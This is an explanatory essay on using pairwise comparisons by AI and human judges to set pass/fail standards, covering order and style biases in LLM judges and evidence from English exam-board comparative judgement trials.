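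By mid-2026 the best pass rate was 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The best agent's odds against the professional had risen from 1:39 to about 1:5. If one quality scale held for all the projects, the newer agent would beat the older one 88% of the time but still fail about five projects out of six.

The same article describes a test of AI judges on these projects. The judges ranked the new agents correctly, but their estimated pass rates were almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8. A judge that is lenient toward every agent can still rank them correctly, so a correct ranking is weak evidence that the judge can decide which work should pass.

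### Letting the judge reject both answers

One remedy is to add "neither is acceptable" to the options. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use this option to train a reward model, which scores answers so that a system can pick the best of several. Here are invented results for two pairs of answers:

| Pair | Chooses A | Chooses B | Rejects both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answers | 48% | 32% | 20% |
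| Poor answers | 30% | 20% | 50% |

If rejections are left out, A wins 60% of the time in both rows. Rho and Lee instead score each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its share to the share of rejections. The good answers score 0.88 and 0.47, and the poor ones −0.51 and −0.92. An answer that scores above zero is more likely to be chosen than rejected. In their experiments, a system that returned an answer only if it cleared a calibrated threshold made 70% fewer false acceptances than one that always returned the best candidate.

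This makes the zero depend on the people or models making the choices, and Rho and Lee expect it to differ between prompts. A factual question may have a stricter threshold than a creative one. An evaluator who already has a pass standard needs to tie the comparisons to it, and there are three main ways to do so.

### Comparing each output with a borderline answer

The simplest way to turn comparisons into pass decisions is to find an answer that people consider only just acceptable and compare every output with it. An output passes if it wins. The judge doesn't need a scale, and the evaluator can read the borderline answer to see what the standard means in practice.

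Mazeika and colleagues used a version of this with human graders, except that the comparison was with a professional's finished work. They had first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Replacing the professional's work with a borderline example would lower the standard.

A borderline answer is usually a useful standard only for other answers to the same task. A gate that handles thousands of different prompts would need thousands of borderline answers, or a judge that can compare answers to different questions while accounting for how hard each question is.

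The comparison answer also affects how informative the verdicts are. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed model, which they call the anchor (a term unrelated to anchoring bias). They had judges compare all pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts, then checked how well each model would have served as the anchor.

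With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from comparisons with Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the ranking from all pairs. Comparisons with o3, the strongest model, gave a tau of 0.818. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so its results on those prompts couldn't show how the other models ranked relative to each other.

This wastes a lot of data. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting this difference takes about 617 such prompts. With o3 as the opponent, only 45% of prompts separate a typical pair of models, so the test would need 1,372 prompts in total.

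When comparisons are used to make pass decisions, the comparison answer has to be on the borderline between passing and failing. If nearly every output beats that answer, the comparisons are of little use for finding the best output, but a pass decision doesn't require finding it. Replacing the borderline answer with a mid-ranked one would improve the ranking but change the standard for passing. An evaluator who wants both a leaderboard and pass decisions may need separate comparisons for each.

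### Placing linking answers on a scale

The evaluator can compare a new output with several linking answers whose pass status is known, instead of relying on one borderline answer. The evaluator then uses the Bradley–Terry model to place the new output on the same scale as them.

Suppose earlier comparisons put a narrow fail at 0 and a narrow pass at 1, and the evaluator sets the cut at 0.5. A new output wins 7 of 10 comparisons with the fail and 4 of 10 with the pass. Its estimated quality is 0.71, the value at which the model predicts 11 wins out of 20. The output passes, but the standard error is about 0.46 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.6, so twenty comparisons aren't enough to settle a case this close.

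Linking answers only help if they overlap in quality with the new work. If an output beats every linking answer, it must be above them on the scale, but the verdicts can't show how far above. *Pairwise comparison scale extension using core linking sets* (2022) addresses this problem when extending a scale of primary school writing to secondary school texts, by linking the scales through the 82 strongest primary texts and the 32 weakest secondary ones.

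In a simulation of this design, pairing texts from the two groups at random wasted 32.5% of the comparisons between groups on secondary texts that had won or lost every time. Choosing texts from the overlap wasted none and reduced the standard deviation of the estimated gap between the groups from 0.162 to 0.072.

The estimate was still too high, at 7.27 compared with a true gap of 6.97. That error is about four times the standard deviation, so an evaluator who looked only at how little the estimate varied would be too confident in it. The error came from texts at the extremes, so a standard set near the end of a scale is particularly prone to it.

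### Mapping marks with simplified pairs

Simplified pairs is a method from school examinations for carrying a cut score from an old test to a new one. It requires that answers to both tests already have marks. An evaluator could use it when a gate has a working cut on last year's prompts and needs one for this year's. Benton, Cunningham and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining to statistical equating*, describe the procedure, with "script" meaning one candidate's answers to a test:

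1. Collect marked scripts from both tests, leaving out those with zero or full marks.
2. Pair each old script with a new one, using each script once if possible. The difference in marks should vary from pair to pair, from at least 20% of the maximum in favour of the old script to 20% in favour of the new one.
3. Have a judge pick the better script in each pair, allowing for the difficulty of the two tests.
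4. Use logistic regression to estimate how the chance that the new script wins depends on the difference in marks.
5. Find the difference at which the new script has an even chance, and add it to the old boundary.

Suppose the marks go up to 100 and the regression gives:

log-odds(new script judged better) = a + 0.1 × (new mark − old mark)

Each extra mark on the new script adds 0.1 to its log-odds of winning. The constant a is the log-odds when both scripts have the same mark. If a is −0.3, a new script wins 43% of the time against an old one with the same mark, which suggests that marks are easier to earn on the new test.

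The chance is even when −0.3 + 0.1 × (new mark − old mark) = 0, so the new script needs 3 more marks than the old one. An old boundary of 62 therefore becomes a new boundary of 65.

With 300 pairs and mark differences spread evenly from −20 to 20, the estimate's standard error is about 1.3 marks, and the 95% interval for the new boundary runs from about 62.4 to 67.6. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to the marks, the fitted curve is nearly flat and may give no usable interval. Benton and colleagues call this "flatlining". It is a helpful warning, since the older method based on a Bradley–Terry scale still produces a finite interval in that case.

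The regression above assumes that the two tests differ by the same number of marks at every level. A more flexible version first converts each mark to log(mark/(maximum − mark)), then gives the old and new marks separate coefficients. In a worked example, five examiners judged 289 pairs from two sociology tests marked out of 75. With the simple version, the new test came out 2.6 marks harder overall. The flexible version moved the grade A boundary from 53 to 52.6 and the grade E boundary from 32 to 27.3. The intervals were about eight marks wide, so the apparent difference between these two shifts could be noise.

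The older method needs many comparisons per script to estimate each one's quality. Simplified pairs skips that estimate, so the same number of comparisons can cover far more scripts. *Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales* (2021) reports simulations in which 300 comparisons that used each script once were about as precise as 1,500 comparisons among 50 scripts from each test. The 95% intervals contained the true difference in 94% to 96% of simulations.

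Those simulated verdicts followed the model that the method assumes, in which log-odds rise linearly with the mark difference and every judge has the same line. They show that the statistics work, but real judges may not follow this model. The results still suggest that anyone with a cheap model judge will gain more from collecting more answers than from calling the judge again on the same few.

### How answer order moves the cut

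Suppose the program always displays the new script first, and the judge's order preference adds 0.4 to the log-odds of whichever script comes first. The fitted constant rises from −0.3 to 0.1. The new script now has an even chance of being preferred when it has 1 mark fewer than the old one, so the boundary is 61 instead of 65.

| Display order | Fitted constant | Extra marks for an even chance | New boundary |
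| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No order effect | −0.3 | 3 | 65 |
| New script always first | 0.1 | −1 | 61 |
| New script always second | −0.7 | 7 | 69 |

The order effect lowers the pass boundary by four marks, which benefits every later output, even one that no judge compares with anything. The error equals the order effect divided by the effect of one mark, here 0.4/0.1. If the judge's verdicts depended half as much on the marks, with a slope of 0.05, the same order effect would lower the boundary by eight marks.

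Collecting more pairs makes this worse in one respect, because it narrows the interval around the wrong number. With 300 pairs, the interval around 61 already excludes 65.

An order effect of 0.4 is modest for a language model. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to verdicts on news summaries and estimated an order term of −1.1 for GPT-4o mini. At 0.1 per mark, an effect of that size would move a boundary by 11 marks.

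Randomizing the order fixes the problem here, though it does little for a single verdict. A new script with 3 extra marks wins 60% of comparisons when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 50%, so the crossing point stays at 3. This depends on the order effect being the same size for new and old scripts.

The same error occurs with a borderline answer that always appears second. Suppose the borderline answer is worth 65 on the new test. The log-odds that an output beats it are then:

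log-odds(output wins) = 0.1 × (output's mark − 65) + 0.4

An output worth 61 has an even chance of winning, so the gate's real standard is 61. An output worth 62 should win 43% of the time but wins 52%. Putting the borderline answer first would raise the standard to 69. A prompt template with a fixed slot for the reference answer will shift the standard in one direction or the other.

### Ties and contradictory verdicts

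A pass/fail gate needs a rule for ties with the borderline answer. If outputs win 35% of comparisons, tie 30% and lose 35%, the pass rate is 65% when ties pass and 35% when they fail. If the borderline answer is acceptable, an equally good output should pass, and Mazeika and colleagues count ties as passes.

Letting an output pass when it ties with the borderline answer is dangerous if the evaluator also counts disagreement between the two orders as a tie. A judge that always picks the first answer would then tie every output with the borderline answer, and every output would pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on about nine in ten of Zhang and colleagues' summary pairs when the order was swapped, so using it as the judge would pass almost everything. If ties failed instead, the same judge would reject almost everything. It is safer to let an output pass on a tie only if the judge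 calls a tie in both orders, and to send contradictory verdicts to a person.

Ties are less of a problem in simplified pairs. Counting each tie as half a win for each script leaves the crossing point unchanged if ties are equally likely on either side of it. Counting ties as wins for the new script would lower the boundary.

With several linking answers, the verdicts can also form a cycle. For example, the new output might beat a known pass and lose to a known fail, even though the pass beats the fail. The Bradley–Terry model then places the output between the two, and the decision depends on how many comparisons the evaluator made with each linking answer. Using a single borderline answer would prevent this contradiction, but the result would depend on which answer the evaluator picked.

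*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested for such contradictions on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, and found them in 10.8% of cases with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B. A judge with a consistent idea of quality could still produce contradictions at these rates, because some verdicts between close answers go the wrong way. If A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a cycle 13% of the time.

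If all the linking answers are in one prompt, the judge's preference between two answers can also depend on which others are present. When the judge ranked three answers, replacing one reversed its preference between the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the replaced answer's position. Comparing the output with one linking answer at a time avoids this.

### Outputs close to the boundary

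If each mark adds 0.1 to an output's log-odds of winning a comparison, an output worth 5 marks more than the borderline answer wins a single comparison 62% of the time, so the gate rejects it 38% of the time. Taking the majority of 11 independent verdicts would raise its chance of passing to 80%, and 51 would raise it to 96%.

Repeated calls on the same pair are rarely that independent. They converge on the judge's usual verdict for that pair, which may be wrong. In Yagubyan's tests, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for their question, but this rate varied widely. For each of the two judges, it was 6% or less on at least half of the 29 questions and above 20% on eight. It took 11 runs on average to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability, and 15 for the noisiest questions. Outputs near a cut are likely to resemble the noisy questions, since they are by definition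 close to the borderline answer.

Comparing an output with several borderline answers is therefore better than repeating one comparison many times. Any peculiarity of a single borderline answer, such as an unusually good opening paragraph, affects every verdict that uses it.

More comparisons per output also can't correct an error in the cut. If simplified pairs puts the cut at 65 when it should be 63, an output worth 64 will fail even if the evaluator measures it precisely. A reasonable gate passes outputs that are clearly above the cut, fails those clearly below it, and sends the rest to a person. The middle band has to allow for uncertainty in both the output's score and the cut.

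### How style affects comparisons and ratings

Tripathi and colleagues provide the strongest case for using ratings instead of comparisons. They tested four judges, a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. For each pair of answers from MT-Bench, they recorded which answer the judge preferred, then had a model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its facts. The judge then evaluated the pair again, using both comparisons and ratings from 1 to 7.

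| Judge | Preferences flipped, comparisons | Preferences flipped, ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

On average, the rewriting flipped about 35% of preferences from comparisons and 9% of those from ratings. The larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones. The judges saw each comparison in both orders, so position bias doesn't explain the difference.

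Such a preference can also raise a weak model's rank. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but much less in one based on ratings.

A grader's preference for style can shift the standard for passing a gate, as the order effect can. If the grader favors assertive answers and new outputs are more assertive than the borderline answer, the outputs gain an advantage in every comparison and the standard falls. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct this, because their style stays the same. Borderline and linking answers should therefore be similar in style and length to the outputs they test.

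### How much coarse scores hide

Some of the difference between 35% and 9% may come from the coarseness of the ratings. Suppose the judge's underlying impression is 5.6 for one answer and 5.3 for the other, and an assertive rewrite raises the weaker one to 5.9. A comparison would now favor the rewritten answer. Ratings in whole numbers would only change from 6 and 5 to a tie at 6, even though the bias is 0.6 points in both cases.

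A bias of less than one point can create or break a tie between whole-number ratings, but it cannot reverse the order of two different ratings. A low flip rate for ratings is therefore weak evidence that style doesn't affect them.

In this study, the judges' ratings tied 85% to 93% of the time on answers that followed their instructions equally well, compared with 2% to 7% for comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues describe weighting each possible score by its probability, which normally breaks ties, so either the judges put nearly all the probability on one score or the ratings were rounded.

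*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that listen to speech, shows how tied ratings can hide a bias. Making a recording louder changed one judge's average rating by 0.000, but in comparisons the same judge preferred the louder version 59% of the time. Its bias against sad voices appeared in both formats. It chose a sad voice over a neutral one only 33% of the time and gave sad voices clearly lower ratings.

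Coarseness probably isn't the whole explanation. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that obeyed three formatting instructions with one that broke some of them, and made the worse answer more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, while ratings stayed about as accurate as before. Ratings counted as correct only if the better answer scored higher, so ties could not have produced this result.

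That is good evidence that ratings can be more robust, but it concerns two judges and rules that a simple program can check. The flips on MT-Bench are harder to interpret because OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the answers, and many of the originals came from much weaker models, so some rewrites may really have been better. A neutral rewrite by the same model would have shown how many preferences flip without added assertiveness or flattery. Using unrounded mean ratings, and treating ties the same way in both methods, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from coarse scores.

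### Do comparisons order answers better?

The main argument for comparisons is that they capture differences too small to change a rating. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which comparisons agreed better with human judgements, because each answer gives the judge a reference point for the other. They also cite findings that comparisons are more biased toward length and tone, whether the judge is a person or a model, while ratings are easier to manipulate with text designed to deceive the judge.

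Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that judges are better at ordering answers than at scoring them. Sood compared GPT-4.1 nano's scores for 480 chatbot answers with reference scores from GPT-5. The correlation was only 0.39, and 61% of GPT-4.1 nano's scores were exactly 0.85. But when GPT-4.1 nano gave two answers different scores, it agreed with GPT-5 about which was better 73.6% of the time.

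These two results are closer than they look. For bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.39 implies that two graders will put about 63% of pairs in the same order. Sood's 73.6% agreement leaves out GPT-4.1 nano's ties, and counting them as half right lowers it to 64.1%.

Sood also reports 84.6% accuracy for answers to the same prompt, but this comes from only 26 pairs, excluding ties. In 18 of them, one answer came from a model set up to be unhelpful, and the judge got all 18 right. It got 4 of the other 8 right, the rate expected from guessing.

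More importantly, Sood derived all these comparisons from ratings. GPT-4.1 nano never saw two answers together, so the results can't show whether seeing them together would help it do better. They do support relying more on the order of its scores than on how far apart they are.

Yagubyan had the same judges compare pairs of answers and rate each answer on a 10-point scale. The comparisons often produced a clear favourite, but the average difference between the ratings of two answers was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can produce an apparent winner even when the preference is weak or nonexistent.

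The ratings may contain more evidence than this suggests. Each average came from 50 scores. The standard deviation was 0.9 for one set of answers and 0.6 for the other, so chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.12. The observed differences are about 1.5 and 3 times as large. Some of the comparisons may therefore have detected small but real differences in quality that a single whole-number rating would usually miss.

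### Choosing the input for a gate

For a requirement that an output either meets or doesn't, such as a safe drug dose, the judge should rate each output or check it against a list. Sood favours comparisons but says win rates are not enough for absolute safety thresholds. The evaluator can use human verdicts to set the passing score and can measure the judge's errors directly.

Comparisons make more sense when people can recognise good work but struggle to write down what makes it good, as Mazeika and colleagues found with design projects. They also suit a choice between two versions of a system when either would be acceptable. A pass decision based on comparisons needs borderline answers for its tasks, each comparison run in both orders, and a check on whether style alone can change the result.

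Simplified pairs uses ratings to decide which outputs pass, and comparisons only to determine how far to move the pass threshold when the tasks change. Random errors in single verdicts largely average out over a few hundred pairs, but a consistent preference for one position or style does not, so it biases the new threshold.

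## Carrying a pass standard to a new test: evidence from human judges

Simplified pairs works only if judges can tell which of two scripts is better when the scripts answer different questions. English exam boards and their regulator have tested whether people, mostly experienced examiners, can do this. Their trials are the most direct evidence on whether comparisons can carry a pass standard to a new test.

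### Why exam boundaries have to move

Students in England take GCSE exams at about 16 and A levels at about 18. The questions are new each year, so a paper is usually slightly easier or harder than the last one. The grade boundaries have to move to compensate, or students would get better grades for the same work in a year with an easy paper.

Suppose 70% of students reached last year's boundary of 62 marks, but only 60% reach 62 this year. The boundary should come down if this year's paper was harder but stay at 62 if the students were weaker, and the marks alone can't show which happened.

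Statisticians can separate differences in difficulty between two exam papers from differences in student ability if the papers share some questions, if some students took both, or if the two groups of students are known to be equally able. Curcin and Lee (2025), in *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods*, point out that live exams often meet none of these conditions. For example, reusing questions could reveal them in advance, and few students sit both papers.

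England's exam boards mostly rely on a method called comparable outcomes, which keeps the national share of students at each grade roughly constant. In the example, the boards would lower the boundary until about 70% passed again. This prevents grade inflation, but it would also hide a real rise or fall in what students can do.

Comparisons add evidence from the scripts themselves. The hard part for examiners is allowing for the difference in difficulty between the two papers. If they allow for only a share of it, the result is:

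new boundary = old boundary + (share allowed for × true difference in marks)

In the earlier example, the new test was 3 marks easier, so the old boundary of 62 should become 65. Examiners who allow for a third of the difference would set it at 63. An examiner who ignores difficulty and counts right answers would leave it at 62.

### The OCR pilots

*A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement* (Benton, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes 13 exercises run by OCR, one of England's exam boards, in subjects including geography, sociology, English language and business. The researchers used comparisons of scripts from two exam sessions to estimate 36 grade boundaries for the later session, then checked these estimates against the boundaries OCR had set.

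The estimates ranged from 8% of the available marks below the actual boundary to 8% above it, and averaged 1% below. In six of the 36 cases, the actual boundary was outside the estimate's 95% interval. If both methods were estimating the same correct boundary, chance would produce about two such cases. None of the six was more than 2 marks outside the interval.

This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because nobody knew whether the actual boundaries were right. OCR had set them largely through comparable outcomes, so a disagreement could come from an error in either method. Benton and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the estimates are plausible.

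The actual boundaries also hardly moved between sessions. None changed by more than 3 marks, and 12 of the 36 didn't change at all, so leaving every boundary where it was would have come within 3 marks of OCR's decision every time. The comparisons missed by about 6 marks in the worst cases, on English papers marked out of 80.

The direction of the changes is more encouraging. Of the 24 boundaries that moved, the comparisons pointed the opposite way for only three. Guessing would have done much worse, but the 24 results aren't independent, because the estimates for different grades on one paper use the same comparisons.

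The margins of error were fairly wide. A typical 95% interval was about ±4% of the marks for the overall difference between two papers and ±5% for a single boundary. On an 80-mark paper, 5% is 4 marks. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 marks and the boundary is at the average, half the students pass. Raising the boundary by 4 marks reduces the pass rate to 37%, and lowering it by 4 marks increases the rate to 63%.

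Designs that used most scripts only once took about 30 hours of examiners' time per exercise, usually split among six people. Designs that put each script into many comparisons took between 46 and 139 hours and were no more precise. These figures include seven exercises that OCR used to set real boundaries in autumn 2020, when the pandemic had left it without the usual statistics. A qualification with several papers needs an exercise for each one, so even the quicker designs take more examiner time than the existing procedure.

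One of the pilots also shows how a poor choice of scripts can distort the result. OCR's first simplified pairs exercise didn't cover a wide enough range of marks. Its estimates for the top grades were up to 8 marks higher than those from two other designs on the same English paper, and its estimate for the lowest grade was up to 4 marks lower. The intervals at the top grades were wide enough to indicate a problem.

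### A test with a known answer

Curcin and Lee work at Ofqual, England's exam regulator, and they had the benchmark that the OCR pilots lacked. Each year, the National Reference Test measures whether 16-year-olds are improving in English and maths. More than 6,000 students take it in each subject, using eight booklets, and every question appears in two of them. Because this overlap links all eight booklets, a statistical model fitted to the answers of more than 26,000 students per subject can estimate which marks on two booklets represent the same ability.

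The researchers chose pairs of booklets with no questions in common and treated one as the old test and the other as the new one. They recruited 24 examiners in each subject, who had to judge for themselves which booklet was harder. Each of the 17 exercises used one of three designs: simplified pairs, an older design with many comparisons per script, or, in English only, rankings of four scripts at a time. The researchers repeated nearly every exercise with different examiners and a new selection or pairing of scripts.

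| Result | English writing, 25 marks | Maths, 50 marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference between booklets | Almost none | Up to about 2 marks |
| Average error, simplified pairs | Under 1 mark | Nearly 2 marks |
| Average error, many comparisons per script | Under 1 mark | About 1 mark |
| Average gap between the two runs | 0.60 to 0.92 marks | 0.82 to 1.27 marks |

The English results look excellent, but the booklets were equally difficult, so the right answer was to leave the boundary alone. Examiners who ignored difficulty would have got it right. The results are therefore good evidence that comparisons don't add large errors, but they provide almost no evidence that examiners can allow for a harder paper.

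The results were worse in maths, which was a better test. The booklets never differed by more than about 2 marks at a key boundary, so leaving every boundary unchanged would have been wrong by about 2 marks at worst and by less on average. Simplified pairs was off by nearly 2 marks on average, so it probably did worse than making no adjustment. The older design may also have done no better than making no adjustment. When the true differences are this small, even a fairly good method could fail to improve on leaving the boundaries alone, so comparisons might still help more when papers differ more.

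The repeated runs show that much of the maths error was systematic. If the average error of nearly 2 marks had arisen independently in each run, two runs would typically have differed by nearly 3 marks, but they differed by less than half that. Most of the error must therefore have been common to both groups of examiners, and a third group would probably have reproduced it. It could have come from the examiners' shared view of the booklets or from the way the analysis turned their choices into marks.

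### Work from the easier test

A shared tendency to favour work from easier tests would produce this kind of error. A student who answers most of an easy paper correctly can look better than an equally able student who struggles with a hard one. Curcin and Lee cite 1988 research by Good and Cresswell, which found that examiners gave lower grades on harder versions of an exam than statistical predictions implied. Those examiners graded scripts one at a time, though, and the predictions may have been wrong.

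To test for this bias, Curcin and Lee looked at the few maths boundaries where the booklets differed by more than 1.5 marks. They split the results by design (two), method of analysis (two) and whether the new booklet was easier or harder, which gave eight sets. Six of the eight were consistent with the bias.

The results were most worrying when the new booklet was easier. The correct boundary was higher than the old one, but it came out lower in all four sets of results. Allowing too little for difficulty can't explain this by itself, since examiners who made no allowance would have left the boundary unchanged. They may have mistaken the easier booklet for the harder one, or something else about the scripts may have impressed them. When the new booklet was harder, simplified pairs gave about the right adjustment and the older design gave too little.

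There were only a few such boundaries, all in maths, so the size of the bias is uncertain. Curcin and Lee add that studies that found no bias, including the one in *Comparing the simplified pairs method*, tended to involve small differences in difficulty, where such a bias would be hard to detect.

An experiment with a larger difference in difficulty suggests that examiners can allow for part of it. Researchers split a GCSE maths exam into two halves worth 50 marks each. The same 16,345 students had answered both halves, so the researchers knew that the second was 5.0 marks harder. Six examiners used simplified pairs to compare scripts from the two halves, and their choices implied a difference of 3.4 marks, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 4.3. All six got the direction right, but together they allowed for only about two thirds of the difference. A boundary based on their choices would be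 1.6 marks too high for students who took the harder half.

### Scale separation reliability

Studies that build a quality scale from many comparisons usually report a figure called scale separation reliability. It estimates how much of the spread in the scripts' estimated qualities is real, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none. The formula subtracts the part of the spread that comes from estimation error:

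reliability = (variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimates

If the estimates have a variance of 4 and an average squared standard error of 0.8, the reliability is (4 − 0.8)/4, or 0.80. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2018), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, caution that the measure comes from the analysis of ordinary tests and may mean something different for comparisons.

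Some of the highest reported reliability values come from adaptive designs, which use earlier results to choose pairs of similar quality. This seems efficient, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds little information. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays this way and reported a reliability of 0.97.

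But an adaptive design can preserve the effects of luck. Suppose an average essay happens to win its first few comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model places it 2 units above average. If its next opponents are average essays, the model predicts it will win 88% of the time. It wins only half, so its estimate falls back toward its true value. An adaptive design instead gives it opponents that also have estimates near 2, many of which were lucky too. The model predicts it will win half of these comparisons, and it does, so its estimate stays too high.

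Unlucky essays stay too low for the same reason. The estimates remain too spread out, and the extra comparisons reduce their standard errors. Both effects raise the reliability figure. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) found in simulations that an adaptive design could give a reliability above 0.8 even when the verdicts were random.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same problem with real English essays. Their adaptive exercise gave a reliability of 0.97. When they had a subset of the essays compared in every possible pairing, the reliability was 0.82. Error therefore made up 18% of the variance, not 3%, so the typical error relative to the spread of the scores was about 2.4 times as large as the adaptive figure implied.

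A separate exercise without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only 0.70. Yet its scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for other essays by the same students. Someone choosing between the two designs by reported reliability would have picked the one that agreed slightly less with the examiner.

Adaptive pairing isn't the only cause of misleading values. Crompvoets and colleagues (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, cite earlier evidence that the figure can also be too high when judges have different standards, and perhaps when the items differ little in quality. In their simulations, they paired items at random and gave all judges the same standard. With 20 or 30 items of identical quality, the true reliability was zero, but the formula still returned a positive value on average early in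 data collection.

They recommend at least 41 comparisons per item, compared with 12 in an earlier guideline. This is a cautious figure, taken from simulations with few items and little variation in quality, where the formula needed the most data. With 41 comparisons per item, the formula reliably gives a value no more than 0.10 below the true one. A margin of 0.05 takes 72. A scale with fewer comparisons may still be good, but its reported reliability isn't enough to show that.

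Human examiners would need nearly 190 hours to follow this advice for 100 scripts. Comparing each script 41 times takes 2,050 comparisons, since every comparison involves two scripts, and examiners in the OCR exercises made about 11 comparisons per hour. Simplified pairs avoids this problem because it has no quality scale whose reliability needs checking.

Even an accurate reliability figure won't reveal a mistake that all the examiners share. In the Ofqual exercises that built a scale, reliability was very high throughout, including in maths, where the examiners seemed to favour work from the easier booklet.

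### Blank answers and handwriting

Examiners in these exercises get only one marking instruction, to choose the better work overall, so their choices may depend on features that shouldn't count. Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, tested four such features using a 60-mark GCSE physical education exam. They picked 40 scripts from 2019, ten for each feature, and had volunteers copy them out by hand.

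For three of the features, the volunteers made one faithful copy and one altered copy. In the altered copy, they corrected the spelling and grammar, tidied crossings-out, or replaced wrong answers with blanks. For handwriting, the volunteers copied hard-to-read scripts more legibly. None of these changes should have raised the mark, and a blank earns the same zero as a wrong answer. Ten examiners then ranked these scripts, mixed with scripts from 2018, in sets of four. Each examiner saw only one version of any script and didn't know about the changes.

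The table shows the average effect on a script's judged quality, converted to marks. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Change to the script | Average effect (marks) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers replaced with blanks | −5.2 | −9.6 to −0.8 |
| Clearer handwriting | +4.7 | −0.1 to +9.4 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.3 | −2.3 to +4.8 |
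| Tidier appearance | +1.0 | −6.4 to +8.3 |

Blank answers had the clearest effect, which was large for a paper with 60 marks. An earlier experiment on chemistry scripts found an effect of about 2 marks in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. The handwriting result is borderline. Several examiners commented on handwriting while they worked, and one said of a script, "The writing is lovely, which does help a marker".

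The other two results are less reassuring than Chambers and Cunningham suggest. With only ten scripts per feature, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. The interval for appearance allows for a gain of up to 8 marks. The result for spelling has better support, because two other comparative judgement studies also found that spelling had little influence.

Whether the penalty for blanks is an error depends on the standard the exam is meant to apply. A wrong answer can show some understanding that the mark scheme doesn't reward, and an examiner might reasonably prefer it to a blank. But a grade boundary is a number of marks, so if examiners value something that earns no marks, the boundary can differ from the standard they are judging by.

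An irrelevant preference moves a boundary when the feature it concerns is more common in one year's scripts than in the other's. If untidy handwriting is equally common in both years, it affects old and new scripts about equally, and the effect mostly cancels out over a few hundred pairs. But suppose 10% of last year's scripts had many blanks and 30% of this year's do, perhaps because the paper was too long. If those blanks lower a script's judged quality by 5 marks, this year's scripts will look worse by an average of 1 mark, and the new boundary will be 1 mark too high.

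Examiners also differ in how they reach a decision. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements?*, had examiners think aloud. Some compared the two scripts directly, some went through them question by question, and some effectively marked them again. An examiner who marks each script again still has to adjust for difficulty at the end, and comparing the scripts doesn't make that adjustment any more accurate.

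The usual checks on examiners won't detect a bad allowance for difficulty. In seven of the 17 Ofqual exercises, Curcin and Lee removed one examiner whose choices had an unusually weak relationship with the scripts' marks, which sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes made no difference. The rule is sensible for finding careless examiners, but it wouldn't remove someone who counted right answers and ignored difficulty, because those choices would follow the marks closely.

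### A new test of the same skill

A pass standard may have to carry over to a new test, new judges or a different skill. The OCR and Ofqual trials mostly cover new tests of the same skill, with examiners who already know the subject well. They support using comparisons as one source of evidence in that situation, particularly when the statistical alternatives are poor, but not relying on one exercise to settle a boundary to the nearest mark.

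Carrying a standard forward every year also lets errors build up. With simplified pairs in the OCR pilots, the standard error of the overall difference between two papers averaged about 1.5% of the marks. If a board links each year's 100-mark paper only to the previous year's, and the errors are independent, the standard error after ten years is about 4.8 marks. A bias of half a mark in the same direction every year would shift the standard by another 5 marks over that time.

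A bias toward work from easier tests would partly cancel over time if some papers were harder than the last and others easier, but it would build up if papers became steadily easier, because each year's boundary would rise by too little. Comparing new scripts with scripts from the first year would stop the bias from building up, but the comparisons would get harder as the syllabus changed.

### New judges

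Replacing one group of experienced examiners with another seems fairly safe. The two runs of each Ofqual exercise used different examiners, and the boundaries they set differed by about a mark on average. This is good evidence about examiners with similar training and experience, but little evidence about anyone else.

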